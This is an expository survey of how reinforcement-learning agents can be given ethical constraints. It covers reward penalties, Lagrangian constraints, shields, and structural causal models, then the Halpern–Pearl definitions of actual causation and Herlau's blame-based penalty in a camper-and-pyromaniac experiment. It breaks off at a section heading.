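# Ethical constraints on reinforcement-learning agents through causal and counterfactual reasoning

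## Learning agents, causal models and counterfactuals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number that a designer assigns to outcomes, such as a parcel arriving or a patient recovering. People making moral judgements also consider who caused an outcome, what would have happened otherwise and what the person responsible intended. Several lines of research try to build these considerations into an agent's training using causal models, which describe mathematically what depends on what. Reinforcement learning and causal inference developed with virtually no contact, as Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee observe in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

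### States, actions and return

The usual model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

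A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It may be random, in which case it gives each action a probability. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. The goal of training is to find the policy π with the highest expected return, written J(π).

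Suppose a hospital delivery robot can drive fast on each run, for a reward of 10, or slowly, for a reward of 6. The floor is wet on 30% of runs, but the robot's sensors cannot detect the water. The robot crashes whenever it drives fast on a wet floor and never otherwise. It receives its reward even after a crash, and crashes carry no penalty. The policy with the highest return is therefore to drive fast every time, which leads to 30 crashes in 100 runs.

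### Penalty, constraint and filter

Much recent work on ethical agents treats moral good and evil as additional goals for the designer to specify. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) describe two ways to do this, using either a separate reward function for the moral goal or a single reward that combines it with the agent's other goals.

The simplest method is to mix ethical terms into the reward. An early example is the "ethics shaping" of *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), which adds reward for actions that a policy derived from human data marks as ethical. In small simulated tasks, such as driving while rescuing people, the resulting agents could beat the human policies at decisions like saving someone. The same method can subtract reward for bad outcomes. If each crash subtracts w from the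 robot's reward, fast driving earns 10 − 0.3w on average and slow driving earns 6, so fast driving is better until w passes about 13.3. A penalty of 10 therefore doesn't change the robot's behavior, while a penalty of 20 makes it drive slowly along every corridor. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that such weights need tuning and do not guarantee that the unwanted quantity stays below any chosen level.

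A constraint sets that level directly. In a constrained Markov decision process each step carries a cost as well as a reward. For the robot the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Writing J_C(π) for the expected total cost, the task is to maximise J(π) while keeping J_C(π) at or below a limit d. The standard method turns this into a penalty whose weight moves during training:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

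The weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm looks for the policy that maximises L at the current λ, then adjusts λ by the rule

λ ← λ + α(J_C(π) − d),

where α is a step size and λ never drops below zero. While the policy exceeds the limit the penalty grows, and when there is slack it shrinks.

Suppose the hospital tolerates crashes on 10% of runs, and let λ start at 0 with α = 1. The robot drives fast, its crash rate of 0.3 exceeds the limit by 0.2, and λ rises by 0.2 at each update. After 67 updates λ passes 13.3 and slow driving becomes the better choice. The crash rate is now 0, which is 0.1 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.1 per update until fast driving is better again. The process settles into one fast round for every two slow ones, for an average crash rate of exactly 10%. The best policy under this limit chooses at random, driving fast on a third of runs, for an average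 reward of about 7.3. Such mixtures are a known feature of constrained problems. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that a policy that always does the same thing in the same state may be unable to hit the limit exactly.

The robot crashes on 30% of runs throughout the 67 updates, which is a weakness. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) changes the policy quickly but raises λ slowly until the constraint holds, so the penalty can be too small in the meantime. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) reports that in practice the Lagrangian method often violates its constraints during training, which makes it a poor choice where mistakes during learning do real damage. The constraint also limits only an average, so it permits ten crashes in every hundred runs regardless of which ten runs crash.

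When a requirement must hold at every step, designers usually use a filter called a shield. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield assigns each state a set of allowed actions and overrides the policy only when the policy's choice falls outside that set. The learning algorithm stays mostly the same, though *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that it learn from the action the agent carried out, not just the one the policy proposed.

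*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) builds a shield from moral duties. A pre-shield removes impermissible actions before the agent chooses, and a post-shield checks the agent's choice and substitutes a permissible action if necessary. A module that filters actions can also be used to penalize them. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) takes a module that had filtered out rule-breaking actions, or picked the least bad one when every action broke a rule, and uses it to score actions as feedback for the learner.

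A filter is also limited by the information it works from. If it relies on the robot's own sensors, which cannot detect wet floors, it has to either forbid fast driving everywhere or allow it everywhere.

Any penalty, limit or prohibition placed on an agent needs a definition of what it applies to. Whether a crash happened is easy to compute from a log, but computing whether the robot's speed caused it requires a model of how the crash came about.

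### Structural causal models

Suppose a human operator drove the robot by remote control before the hospital automated it. The operator could see water on the floor and slowed down for it, except when distracted. The operator was distracted on one run in three, whether or not the floor was wet.

A structural causal model of this arrangement has four parts. Background variables stand for factors that the model takes as given, here whether the floor is wet and whether the operator is distracted. Modelled variables are the ones the model explains, here speed and crash. An equation for each modelled variable states how other variables determine it:

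- speed = slow if the floor is wet and the operator attentive, otherwise fast
- crash = yes if speed is fast and the floor is wet, otherwise no

Finally, the model assigns a probability to each combination of background values, called a context. Here, the floor is wet with probability 0.3 and the operator is distracted with probability 1/3, independently. Given a context, the equations determine every other value, so all the randomness in the model comes from the background values.

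An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing the variable's equation with that value and leaving every other equation unchanged. Setting speed to "fast", written do(speed = fast), removes the link by which a wet floor slowed the robot down, but the link from a wet floor to a crash remains. Bareinboim and colleagues also allow a whole policy to replace the equation. A learning agent enters the model this way, with its policy replacing the operator's habits.

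| Context | Runs in 100 | Speed under the operator | Crash under the operator | Crash if speed set to fast | Crash if speed set to slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor dry | 70 | fast | no | no | no |
| Floor wet, operator attentive | 20 | slow | no | yes | no |
| Floor wet, operator distracted | 10 | fast | yes | yes | no |

### Three answers to one question

The robot's crash rate when driving fast depends on whether we observe fast runs or order them. In the operator's logs, 10 of the 80 fast runs ended in a crash, a rate of 12.5%. Ordering the robot to drive fast on every run leads to 30 crashes in 100 runs. The logs make fast driving look safer than it is because the operator mostly reserved it for dry floors.

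The counterfactual question concerns one particular run that has already taken place. Suppose the operator drove slowly and nothing went wrong. In this model, the robot would certainly have crashed had it driven fast, since the operator only slows down for water. If a run did end in a crash, the floor must have been wet, and driving slowly would certainly have prevented the crash. Before a run, anyone can predict only that driving slowly instead of fast has a 30% chance of preventing a crash.

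Confusing observation with intervention can lead an agent to choose the worse action, not just misstate a risk. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic where physicians give one treatment only to their oldest patients and another to everyone else. With one natural choice of numbers for their model, nobody in the records recovers on the first treatment and 25% recover on the second. When the treatments are assigned by intervention, the recovery rates are 40% and 20%. An agent that learned from the records alone would pick the second treatment, which is the worse one.

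The ladder named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl has three kinds of question, called seeing, doing and imagining. Trial-and-error learning belongs to doing, because the agent acts and watches the result. "Will braking hard avoid an accident?" is a question about doing, while "Was it the hard braking that prevented the accident?" belongs to imagining.

Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives a three-step procedure for answering questions of this last kind:

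1. Abduction: use the evidence to update the probabilities of the background variables.
2. Action: replace the equation of the variable in question with the hypothetical value.
3. Prediction: recompute the outcome from the changed model and the updated background.

Answering a counterfactual question means inferring the background conditions from the evidence, changing the action, and recomputing the outcome. This works even if the evidence leaves the background uncertain. If a report records only that a run ended without a crash, 90 of the 100 runs in the table match it, and 20 of those had a wet floor. The chance that the robot would have crashed on that run if it had driven fast is therefore 20 in 90, or about 22%, down from 30% before the report.

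Skipping the first step produces a forecast for a typical run instead of an answer about this one. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out that systems that generate video of traffic can make the same mistake. Direct prediction generates what might follow from the scene so far and a new manoeuvre. A counterfactual must also use what actually followed, so that the other drivers behave in the replay as they did on the road.

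The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that counterfactual answers depend strongly on the details of the causal model, including exactly how the background variables enter its equations. Researchers cannot always check these answers by experiment because, as Pearl notes, nobody can treat a patient and also leave the same patient untreated to compare the results.

### Equal outcomes, different causes

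Causal reinforcement learning combines causal modelling with reinforcement learning, but its foundations are not yet settled. Bareinboim and colleagues write that most reinforcement-learning systems neither represent causal models explicitly nor reason causally, and that attempts to add causal knowledge still lack a cohesive basis. They propose treating every learning environment as a structural causal model, whether or not the agent has access to that model.

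Much of the demonstrated benefit of causal reinforcement learning is higher reward. In one example, casino machines pay out according to hidden factors that also influence which machine gamblers choose. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time, but would win 45% of the time on the other machine. If an algorithm assigns machines at random, the two appear equally good because each pays out 30% of the time. An algorithm that takes the gambler's intended choice as an input learns to pick the other machine. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also lists practical problems that causal reasoning might ease, including agents' need for large amounts of data and their poor performance in new settings. Researchers also use causal models to analyze blame and harm.

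Counterfactual reasoning is needed when two policies produce the same results. Suppose that 10 in every 100 parcels are already broken when the hospital robot picks them up. Under policy A, the robot always drives slowly and delivers the parcels as it finds them, so 10 in 100 arrive broken. Under policy B, it first exchanges the broken parcels for sound ones, then drives fast on a third of its runs and breaks 10 in 100 parcels by crashing. A penalty on broken parcels would be the same under both policies, and a limit on broken parcels would allow both or neither. But the parcels broken under B would have arrived whole if the robot had driven slowly, while those broken under A would have arrived broken at any speed. Most people would hold that against B, even if they also thought the robot should have checked its load under A.

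Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, call a training objective factual when it depends only on what occurred. They raise the same difficulty in medicine with two treatments that have equal recovery rates, only one of which kills patients who would otherwise have lived. A counterfactual objective also depends on what would have happened otherwise, so it can distinguish the two treatments, and policy A from policy B. Everyday judgements of fault rely on the same comparison. The textbook chapter *Counterfactual Reasoning* suggests that after an accident with a self-driving car, an investigator might ask what would have happened if the car had turned left instead of braking. If nothing the car could have done would have helped, perhaps the accident was not its fault, although deciding what caused an outcome can take more than one such comparison.

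## When an action is the cause of an outcome

To decide whether an act caused an injury, courts usually ask whether the injury would have happened without the act. If it would not have, the act is a but-for cause of the injury. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, call this but-for test perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases and trace the idea to the philosopher David Hume.

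The test is for an actual cause, meaning an event that brought about a particular outcome on a particular occasion. "David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer" is a claim about an actual cause, and it could be false even though the general claim "smoking causes lung cancer" is true.

Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest, an arsonist drops a lit match there, and the forest burns down. The variables L, M and F stand for lightning, match and fire, and each equals 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the fire needed both lightning and match, the equation is F = L ∧ M, where ∧ means "and". The but-for test then works, because the forest would have survived if either had been absent. If either was enough, the equation is F = L ∨ M, where ∨ means "or". The test then fails, because each would have burned the forest without the other, so neither is a but-for cause of the fire.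 This is called overdetermination.

The but-for test also fails under preemption, when one cause produces the outcome before a backup cause can. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, take an example from legal writing in which two fires are moving toward a house and fire A burns it down before fire B arrives. Fire A is not a but-for cause, because fire B would have destroyed the house anyway, yet many juries would still name fire A as the cause.

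An agent in training could exploit both failures. If its penalty covers only but-for causes, it can start a fire without penalty whenever another fire is already approaching. Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, bases an experiment on such a case, in which a forest will burn down whatever a camper does.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern proposed a definition of actual causation that *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes as still the most influential. Its central idea is that an outcome may depend on its cause only when something else in the situation is changed or held fixed. The definition therefore applies the but-for test in altered situations, and most of its complexity comes from restricting which alterations are allowed.

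Every verdict is relative to a causal model M and a context u. The notation (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in that model and context, and [X ← x′]φ means that φ would be true if an intervention set X to x′. The symbol ¬ means "not". The candidate cause X = x can be one event or several together. It is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The cause and the outcome both happened.
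- AC2: the outcome depends on the cause in a permitted altered situation.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2. Without this condition, dropping a match and sneezing would count as a cause of the fire.

The versions of the definition differ in AC2. The older version divides the model's variables into two groups. Z contains the cause and the variables through which it acts, and W contains the rest. AC2 then requires an alternative value x′ for the cause and some values w for the other variables, such that:

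(a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ

(b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z\*]φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, where z\* stands for the actual values.

Condition (a) is the but-for test with the variables in W set to w, which may differ from their actual values. Condition (b) limits the choice of w. With the cause in place, the outcome must still occur when any of the variables in W are set to their values in w, even if any of the variables in Z are reset to their actual values.

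The first version of the definition, from 2001, tested W only as a whole, and a counterexample led to the check on its subsets. In the counterexample, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. What actually happens is that A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. Under the 2001 version, A's loading is a cause of the death, because the death would depend on it if B had shot and C had not. The check on subsets rules this out, because if only C's action changes, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun.

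Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, replaced both parts of AC2 with a single requirement. There must be a set W of variables, with actual values w\*, and an alternative x′ such that:

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w\*]¬φ

This modified version allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. Condition (b) becomes unnecessary, since holding other variables at those values changes nothing when the cause is left in place. If W is empty, the definition reduces to the ordinary but-for test, so every but-for cause is a cause under all the versions.

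### The fire under both versions

In the example where either source was enough for a fire, we can test the match under the older version by putting L in W and setting it to 0. With no lightning, there is no fire without the match, so (a) holds. With the match, there is a fire whether L stays at 0 or returns to 1, so (b) also holds. The match is therefore a cause, and by the same argument so is the lightning.

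The modified version allows L to be held fixed only at its actual value, 1. The forest then burns with or without the match, so the match alone is not a cause. Setting both L and M to 0 prevents the fire, and neither change is enough by itself. The cause is therefore the pair of events, and the match is part of that cause.

Halpern accepts that calling each event a cause may be an advantage of the older version. The modified version has the advantage of distinguishing this fire from the one that needed both sources, where the match is a cause by itself. Anyone who bases a penalty on the modified version has to decide whether it covers parts of causes. If it doesn't, an agent can escape the penalty by acting alongside someone else whose action would have been enough to produce the outcome.

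Elections give a reason to prefer the modified version. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under the older version, A's 17 voters are causes of the victory and B's two voters are not. If a third candidate, C, joins the ballot and receives no votes, B's voters also become causes of A's victory. This happens because the older version permits a hypothetical situation in which eight of A's voters switch to C, leaving A with nine votes and C with eight. If one of B's voters then switched to C too, A and C would tie, so A's victory depends on that voter staying with B. The modified version does not allow the hypothetical switch by A's eight voters, so B's voters are not causes.

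### Batman and the cannonball

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) applies the modified version to a case of late preemption, in which the backup cause arrives just after the outcome. Batman drops dead of a heart attack. A millisecond later, his body is hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him had he still been alive.

A first model might have three variables: H for the heart attack, C for the cannonball hitting him and D for his death, with D = H ∨ C. This is the model of the overdetermined fire with different letters, so it gives the same verdicts. Under the older version, the heart attack and the cannonball are each a cause, and under the modified version, the pair is a cause. Both verdicts are wrong because the cannonball hit a man who was already dead. The model doesn't represent which process killed him.

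Beckers and colleagues add two variables, S for death by heart attack and K for death by cannonball:

- S = H
- K = C ∧ ¬S
- D = S ∨ K

In the actual context, H, C, S and D are 1, and K is 0. Under the modified version, we test the heart attack by holding K at 0 and setting H to 0. Then S and D are 0 and Batman lives, so the heart attack is a cause. Setting C to 0 leaves S at 1 and Batman dead no matter which variables we hold fixed, so the cannonball is not a cause.

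Holding K at 0 isolates the process that did kill Batman, so we can check whether that process depended on the heart attack. The situation it describes is odd, because a cannonball hits a healthy man and fails to kill him, but it is not a forecast of what would have happened without the heart attack.

The older version takes more steps to reach the same verdicts. For the heart attack, setting C to 0 makes death depend on H. For the cannonball, setting H to 0 makes death depend on C, so condition (a) holds. But condition (b) fails, because it requires Batman to die when K returns to its actual value of 0, and he does not.

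One could object that including S and K builds the answer into the model. Halpern and Pearl consider this objection for a similar case, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle and the first rock shatters it. They replace the variables that record whose rock hit with variables for successive moments. At each moment, the bottle is hit if someone's rock arrives while it is still whole, and it is broken if it was hit at that moment or was already broken. The first throw is still the cause in this model. However, some variable must still distinguish the two possible causes, much as a lawyer might point to the side on which a bullet entered to show who fired it.

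### Causing one thing rather than another

Many causal claims involve a comparison. In an example from Halpern and Pearl, heavy rain soaks a forest in April, and electrical storms follow in May and June. The forest burns in June, but without the rain it would have burned in May. It seems wrong to say that the rain caused the fire. In their model, the rain is a cause of the fire happening in June, but not of there being a fire.

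Beckers and colleagues build such contrasts into the modified version. X = x rather than X = x′ is a cause of φ rather than φ′ if AC1 and AC3 hold and

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w\*]φ′,

where φ′ is an outcome incompatible with φ. An event is a cause in the ordinary sense exactly when some pair of contrasts makes it a cause in this one. Their definition of harm uses this contrastive version, because it compares what happened to someone with a better outcome.

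### Choosing the variables

Halpern and Hitchcock argue that once someone has chosen a model's variables, the world determines the equations, and experiments can in principle check them. The choice of variables, however, is partly subjective. After a serious road accident, an engineer might blame the design of the road, a sociologist the pub beside it and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup. A model can support any of these answers if it includes the right variable. Oxygen cannot be a cause in a model of the forest fire that treats it as background, but it might well be one in a model of fires on Mount Everest.

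Adding variables to a causal model can change whether an event counts as a cause, even when every prediction about the outcome stays the same. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) gives an example from Utrecht, where members of the public watch an underwater camera and ring an online doorbell when fish are waiting at a lock. The lock's operator can also watch. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both miss the fish. Suppose the electricity fails and the public misses the fish, but the operator sees them. Under the 2001 version of the definition, the public's failure is a cause of the lock staying shut, but it is no longer a cause if the model includes a variable for "nobody raised the alert".

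The modified version avoids this problem in fault trees, the engineering diagrams that Caltais and colleagues study, which combine failures using only "and" and "or", but not in general. Halpern adds three variables to the overdetermined fire, for lightning alone, match alone and both together. The fire occurs if any of the three is 1. If the first two are held at their actual value of 0, removing the lightning now prevents the fire, so the lightning becomes a cause by itself, as does the match. Halpern defends this result by arguing that a modeller who includes the mechanism presumably cares about it. But a designer can then turn an agent's action from part of a cause into a full cause by adding variables to the model of the same fire.

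Whether an action is a cause can also depend on which values the variables can take. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If 80 kilograms are enough to kill them, A is a but-for cause and B is not. Under the modified version, B is not a cause. Under the older version, B is not a cause if A could dump only 0 or 100 kilograms, but it is a cause if A could also have dumped 50, because with 50 kilograms from A the fish would have died only if B polluted too. Chockler and Halpern define degrees of responsibility and blame, which allow finer distinctions than yes or no.

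Halpern and Hitchcock suggest ways to criticise a model. Its variables should not be logically related, as "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" are, because no intervention can produce the second without the first. Its verdicts should also stay stable as the modeller adds variables. If a verdict keeps reversing, a lawyer can fairly attack any one model in the series, but a verdict that stops changing deserves more trust.

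### Absences and normality

The definition allows the absence of an event to be a cause. If a doctor forgets to treat a patient on Monday and the patient is still ill on Tuesday, the missed treatment is a but-for cause of the illness continuing. If the hospital has 100 doctors and the model has a variable for each, each of the other 99 doctors' failures to treat the patient is also a cause.

Halpern and Pearl leave the other doctors out of the model. Halpern and Hitchcock instead rank situations by how normal they are, and apply the but-for test using only situations at least as normal as what happened. It is more normal for an assigned doctor to treat the patient than to forget, but less normal for an unassigned doctor to step in than not to, so only the assigned doctor's omission remains a cause.

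A second problem also calls for such a ranking. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has had a change of heart and never added the poison. The target survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, which is the same "or" equation as in the overdetermined fire. Under the older version, the antidote is a cause of survival just as the match is a cause of the fire, although most people would accept only the verdict about the match. Under the modified version, the antidote and the assassin's restraint are together a cause, and each is part of it. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) concludes that causation must involve more than structural equations. With a ranking, the test cannot use the situation in which someone poisons the coffee, because that situation is less normal than what happened.

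Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that ranking situations by normality gives the modeller a great deal of power. A modeller who ranks the actual situation as normal enough can make any causal claim false. They propose justifying a ranking by what usually happens, by moral or institutional rules, or by how a device is supposed to work. But if what counts as a cause depends partly on moral rules, a designer cannot treat causation as a purely factual input to an agent's moral constraints.

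### Rival definitions

Other definitions also hold variables fixed but fail on different cases. The philosopher Ned Hall's version requires every variable on the path from cause to outcome to keep its actual value when other variables change. Suppose two people vote for a measure that needs one vote, and a machine counts the votes. Removing one vote changes the count from two to one, so the other vote cannot qualify as a cause, even though the measure still passes. Hitchcock's earlier definition tests one path at a time. If a switch turns on two lamps and either is enough to light a room, the switch is a but-for cause of the light. But when one lamp is held on to test the path through the other, the switch makes no difference to whether the room is lit, so the definition does not count it as a cause.

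*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts the modified Halpern–Pearl version and lists several newer competing definitions. One defines a cause as a necessary member of a set of events that together suffice for the outcome. Other work has generalised the Halpern–Pearl approach, and *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) gives a more abstract definition that includes it as a special case. *Counterfactual Spaces* reports that new proposals and counterexamples keep appearing, and that some researchers now argue for several notions of actual causation instead of one. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition is the right one.

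When an agent's action is one of two events that were each sufficient for an outcome, the action is a cause under the older version of the definition but only part of a cause under the modified version. Herlau, who uses the older version, calls the practical differences between definitions minute, but they are larger in this case.

### How hard it is to find a cause

Under the modified version, a program testing whether a single event is a cause must search for a set of variables to hold fixed. There are about a million possible sets with 20 other variables, and more than a million billion with 50. Checking one proposed set is quick. Problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check form the class NP, and Halpern proved that testing a single event is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in that class.

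When the candidate cause is a group of events, the program must also show that no smaller group would do. This requirement belongs to co-NP, the counterpart of NP in which a proposed counterexample is easy to check. Problems that combine an NP requirement with a co-NP requirement form the class DP, and deciding causation under the modified version is DP-complete. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) proves that deciding whether an action did harm is equally hard under a definition built on the modified version. The older version is harder still: *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) places it in a corresponding class one level higher.

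Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025) note in *Searching for Actual Causes* that existing exact solvers work only on models with complete equations and two-valued variables. Their algorithm tries interventions and keeps the most promising ones at each stage. It needs only a way to test whether the outcome still occurs, such as a simulator, and a score for how close each intervention comes to preventing it. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and can handle models with randomness, but it finds causes only approximately, and someone must design a suitable score for each problem.

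Beckers and colleagues reply that the difficulty is unlikely to matter in practice, because models for judging harm will have few variables with few values, so a program can check every possibility. In the Batman model, testing the heart attack means trying at most eight sets drawn from C, S and K. Caltais and colleagues prove that in fault trees, checking causation is NP-complete under the 2001 version and its successor but takes only polynomial time under the modified version. A program can apply the modified version to a fault tree by removing the suspected failures and checking whether the system still breaks down. In other settings, keeping the computation small depends on someone having already reduced the situation to a few variables, which brings back the problem of choosing them.

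Beckers and colleagues see a benefit in having to choose a causal model openly. In one of their examples, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead. The system allows its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take control, but the collision is 8 seconds away. The car steers into a safety fence, which injures Bob less severely than the collision would have. The manufacturer's model gives the car two options, to do nothing or to hit the fence. Bob's model adds a third, alerting him, because he says he could have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. The definition does not determine which model is right, but applying it shows that the dispute is over whether the car's action has two possible values or three, and whether Bob could have reacted in time.

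## Training an agent not to be to blame for harm

A designer who has a causal model and a definition of actual cause can penalize an agent only for the outcomes it causes. Herlau was the first to do this for a moral purpose in a learning agent's reward. *Did I do that?* (2021) had already used a measure of blame in reinforcement learning, but to help an exploring agent identify the effects it controls. Herlau's principle is that an agent is to blame for the outcomes of events it causes, and no others.

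### The camper and the pyromaniac

Albert wants to camp in a dry forest and light a campfire. Camping at a safe site brings a reward of 10. An unsafe site is easier to reach and brings 20, but a campfire there burns down the forest, which carries a penalty of 100. A pyromaniac will burn down the forest whatever Albert does.

Albert's total is therefore −100 if he doesn't camp, −90 if he camps safely and −80 if he camps unsafely. Herlau applies Q-learning to this problem. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated return from each action in each state and updates it as the agent acts. The agent learns to camp unsafely. A larger penalty would not change this, because the forest burns in all three cases and the penalty lowers all three totals equally.

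Herlau accepts that a designer could avoid this behavior by adjusting the rewards directly, for example by reducing the reward for the unsafe site, but proposes deriving such adjustments from a causal model and an explicit definition of cause.

### From states to causes

In the causal model, A is the agent's action (0 for none, 1 for safe camping, 2 for unsafe camping), P is 1 if the pyromaniac starts a fire, and F is 1 if the forest burns. The forest burns if A = 2 or P = 1. A fourth variable, for how easy the campfire was to set up, does not affect the analysis. Background variables determine A and P.

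This model does not represent time, but the agent moves through a series of states. Herlau connects the two by using the states to set the background variables. Each background variable starts at 0. The program applies a rule supplied by the designer to every new state, and the first nonzero value becomes permanent. When the forest burns, the program takes the recorded values as the context and computes the actual causes of the fire under the older version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. If Albert camped unsafely and the pyromaniac also struck, the causes are A = 2 and P = 1.

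Causation alone is not enough for blame here, because the pyromaniac's act is a cause of the fire but not something Albert did. The designer could simply label A as the agent's variable and ignore P. But in another forest the agent might influence the pyromaniac, perhaps by leaving matches where he can find them. Herlau therefore has the agent learn from experience which causes it controls. Each cause receives a degree of blame between 0 and 1, and the highest degree scales the penalty:

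penalty = −100 × (highest blame among the causes of the fire)

### Blame as hastening

Control might seem to mean changing the probability of an event. Herlau rejects this measure because an event can be certain to happen eventually under every policy, and an agent that brings it forward still seems to blame. The method measures control by time instead. For a given cause, let T(s, a) be the estimated number of steps until it occurs if the agent takes action a in state s. Let T\*(s) be the longest such time that any available action would give. A first attempt at a definition is

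blame = 1 − T(s, a) / T\*(s).

If the most cautious action would delay the event by 20 steps and the agent's action delays it by only 5, the agent's blame is 0.75. The event here is the cause, such as the unsafe campfire, not the resulting forest fire.

This formula has a gap. One step after the reckless action, the best the agent can do may be to put the event off for 4 steps. If it does so, its blame falls to zero, although the earlier recklessness is about to have its effect. Herlau closes the gap with a running maximum, which remembers the longest delay that was once available:

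T⁺(s₀) = T\*(s₀)

T⁺(sₜ) = max{T⁺(sₜ₋₁) − 1, T\*(sₜ)}

blame = 1 − T(sₜ, aₜ) / T⁺(sₜ)

In the example, T⁺ is now 19, and the agent's blame is 1 − 4/19, or about 0.79. The maximum also lets an agent redeem itself. If it reaches a state where the event is 25 steps away and keeps it there, T⁺ resets to 25 and its blame is zero. Herlau illustrates this with a usually reckless driver who has an accident on a day of careful driving and should not be blamed for it.

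However, the running maximum does not distinguish recklessness from bad luck. Suppose the pyromaniac's fire is 10 steps away on average, and at the next step the agent sees him strike a match, so that one step remains whatever the agent does. T⁺ is 9, and the agent's blame for the pyromaniac's act is 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89. Herlau's experiment avoids this problem because the pyromaniac is equally likely to act at every step and gives no warning.

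Measuring blame by hastening has some support in ordinary judgement. *Hasteners and delayers* (2018) observes that people typically count whatever hastens an event as one of its causes, but not whatever delays it, which fits the verdict that April rain did not cause a June forest fire. The paper explains this by proposing that we call something a cause only if the event could more easily have failed to happen without it. Herlau's formula uses timing alone, so an agent that hastens an event gets blame even if the event could not more easily have failed to happen without the agent's action. The formula also measures hastening proportionally, so cutting someone's remaining life from two days to one would get the same blame as cutting it from forty years to twenty.

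The agent has to estimate these times as it learns. Let p be the estimated chance that the event occurs in the current step, and m the estimated number of steps until it occurs. The basic update is

m(s, a) ← (1 − p)(1 + m(next state, next action)).

For a pyromaniac who acts with probability 0.1 at each step, this estimate converges to 9 further steps. Herlau also tracks the variance so that a designer can use more or less cautious estimates, but the experiment uses the average.

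If Albert burns the forest first, the episode ends and the agent never finds out when the pyromaniac would have acted. Burning the forest can then look like a way of stopping the pyromaniac, which would make a safe camper partly to blame for the pyromaniac's fire. Herlau fills in the missing time with a guess of 10 steps, close to the pyromaniac's average wait, so burning the forest appears to have little effect on him. Herlau reports that other guesses also worked, but the formula implies that a very long one would bring the problem back.

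### What the agents learned

In the experiment, the pyromaniac has a 10% chance of setting the forest on fire at each step, and the agent's actions may fail to take effect. Herlau trained 50 agents with each method and tested each agent on 100 episodes. Both methods store their estimates in tables, use a discount factor of 0.99 and choose a random action 10% of the time during training.

When actions always worked, the Q-learning agents averaged −80.000 on the original reward scale, the total for unsafe camping, and Herlau's agents averaged −90.008, the total for safe camping. When actions were less reliable, the averages were −82.286 and −90.640. Herlau attributes the variation to episodes in which the pyromaniac struck before the agent had camped.

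The paper seems inconsistent about p_A, the parameter that separates the two conditions. Its text defines p_A as the probability that an action has no effect, but its tables give results for p_A = 1 and p_A = 0.7. Under that definition, p_A = 1 would mean that no action ever had an effect, so nobody could camp and every return would be −100. In the tables, p_A must therefore be the probability that an action does have an effect.

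The blame estimates show why Herlau's agents switched. With fully reliable actions, blame was 0.989 for the unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's act. Multiplying the fire's cost by these numbers gives the totals that the agent faced in training:

| Choice | Original total | Blame for the fire | Modified total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No camping | −100 | 0.002 | −0.2 |
| Safe camping | −90 | 0.002 | 9.8 |
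| Unsafe camping | −80 | 0.989 | −78.9 |

Herlau describes the method as learning under the constraint that the agent should not cause harm, but the constraint works as a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh. If the bonus for the unsafe site were more than about 109 instead of 20, the agent would burn down the forest again. In the less reliable condition, blame for the unsafe campfire fell to 0.741 because the action took longer on average to succeed, so a bonus of a little over 80 would be enough. An agent that often fails when it tries to do something dangerous is therefore penalized less when it succeeds.

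### How much the definition contributes

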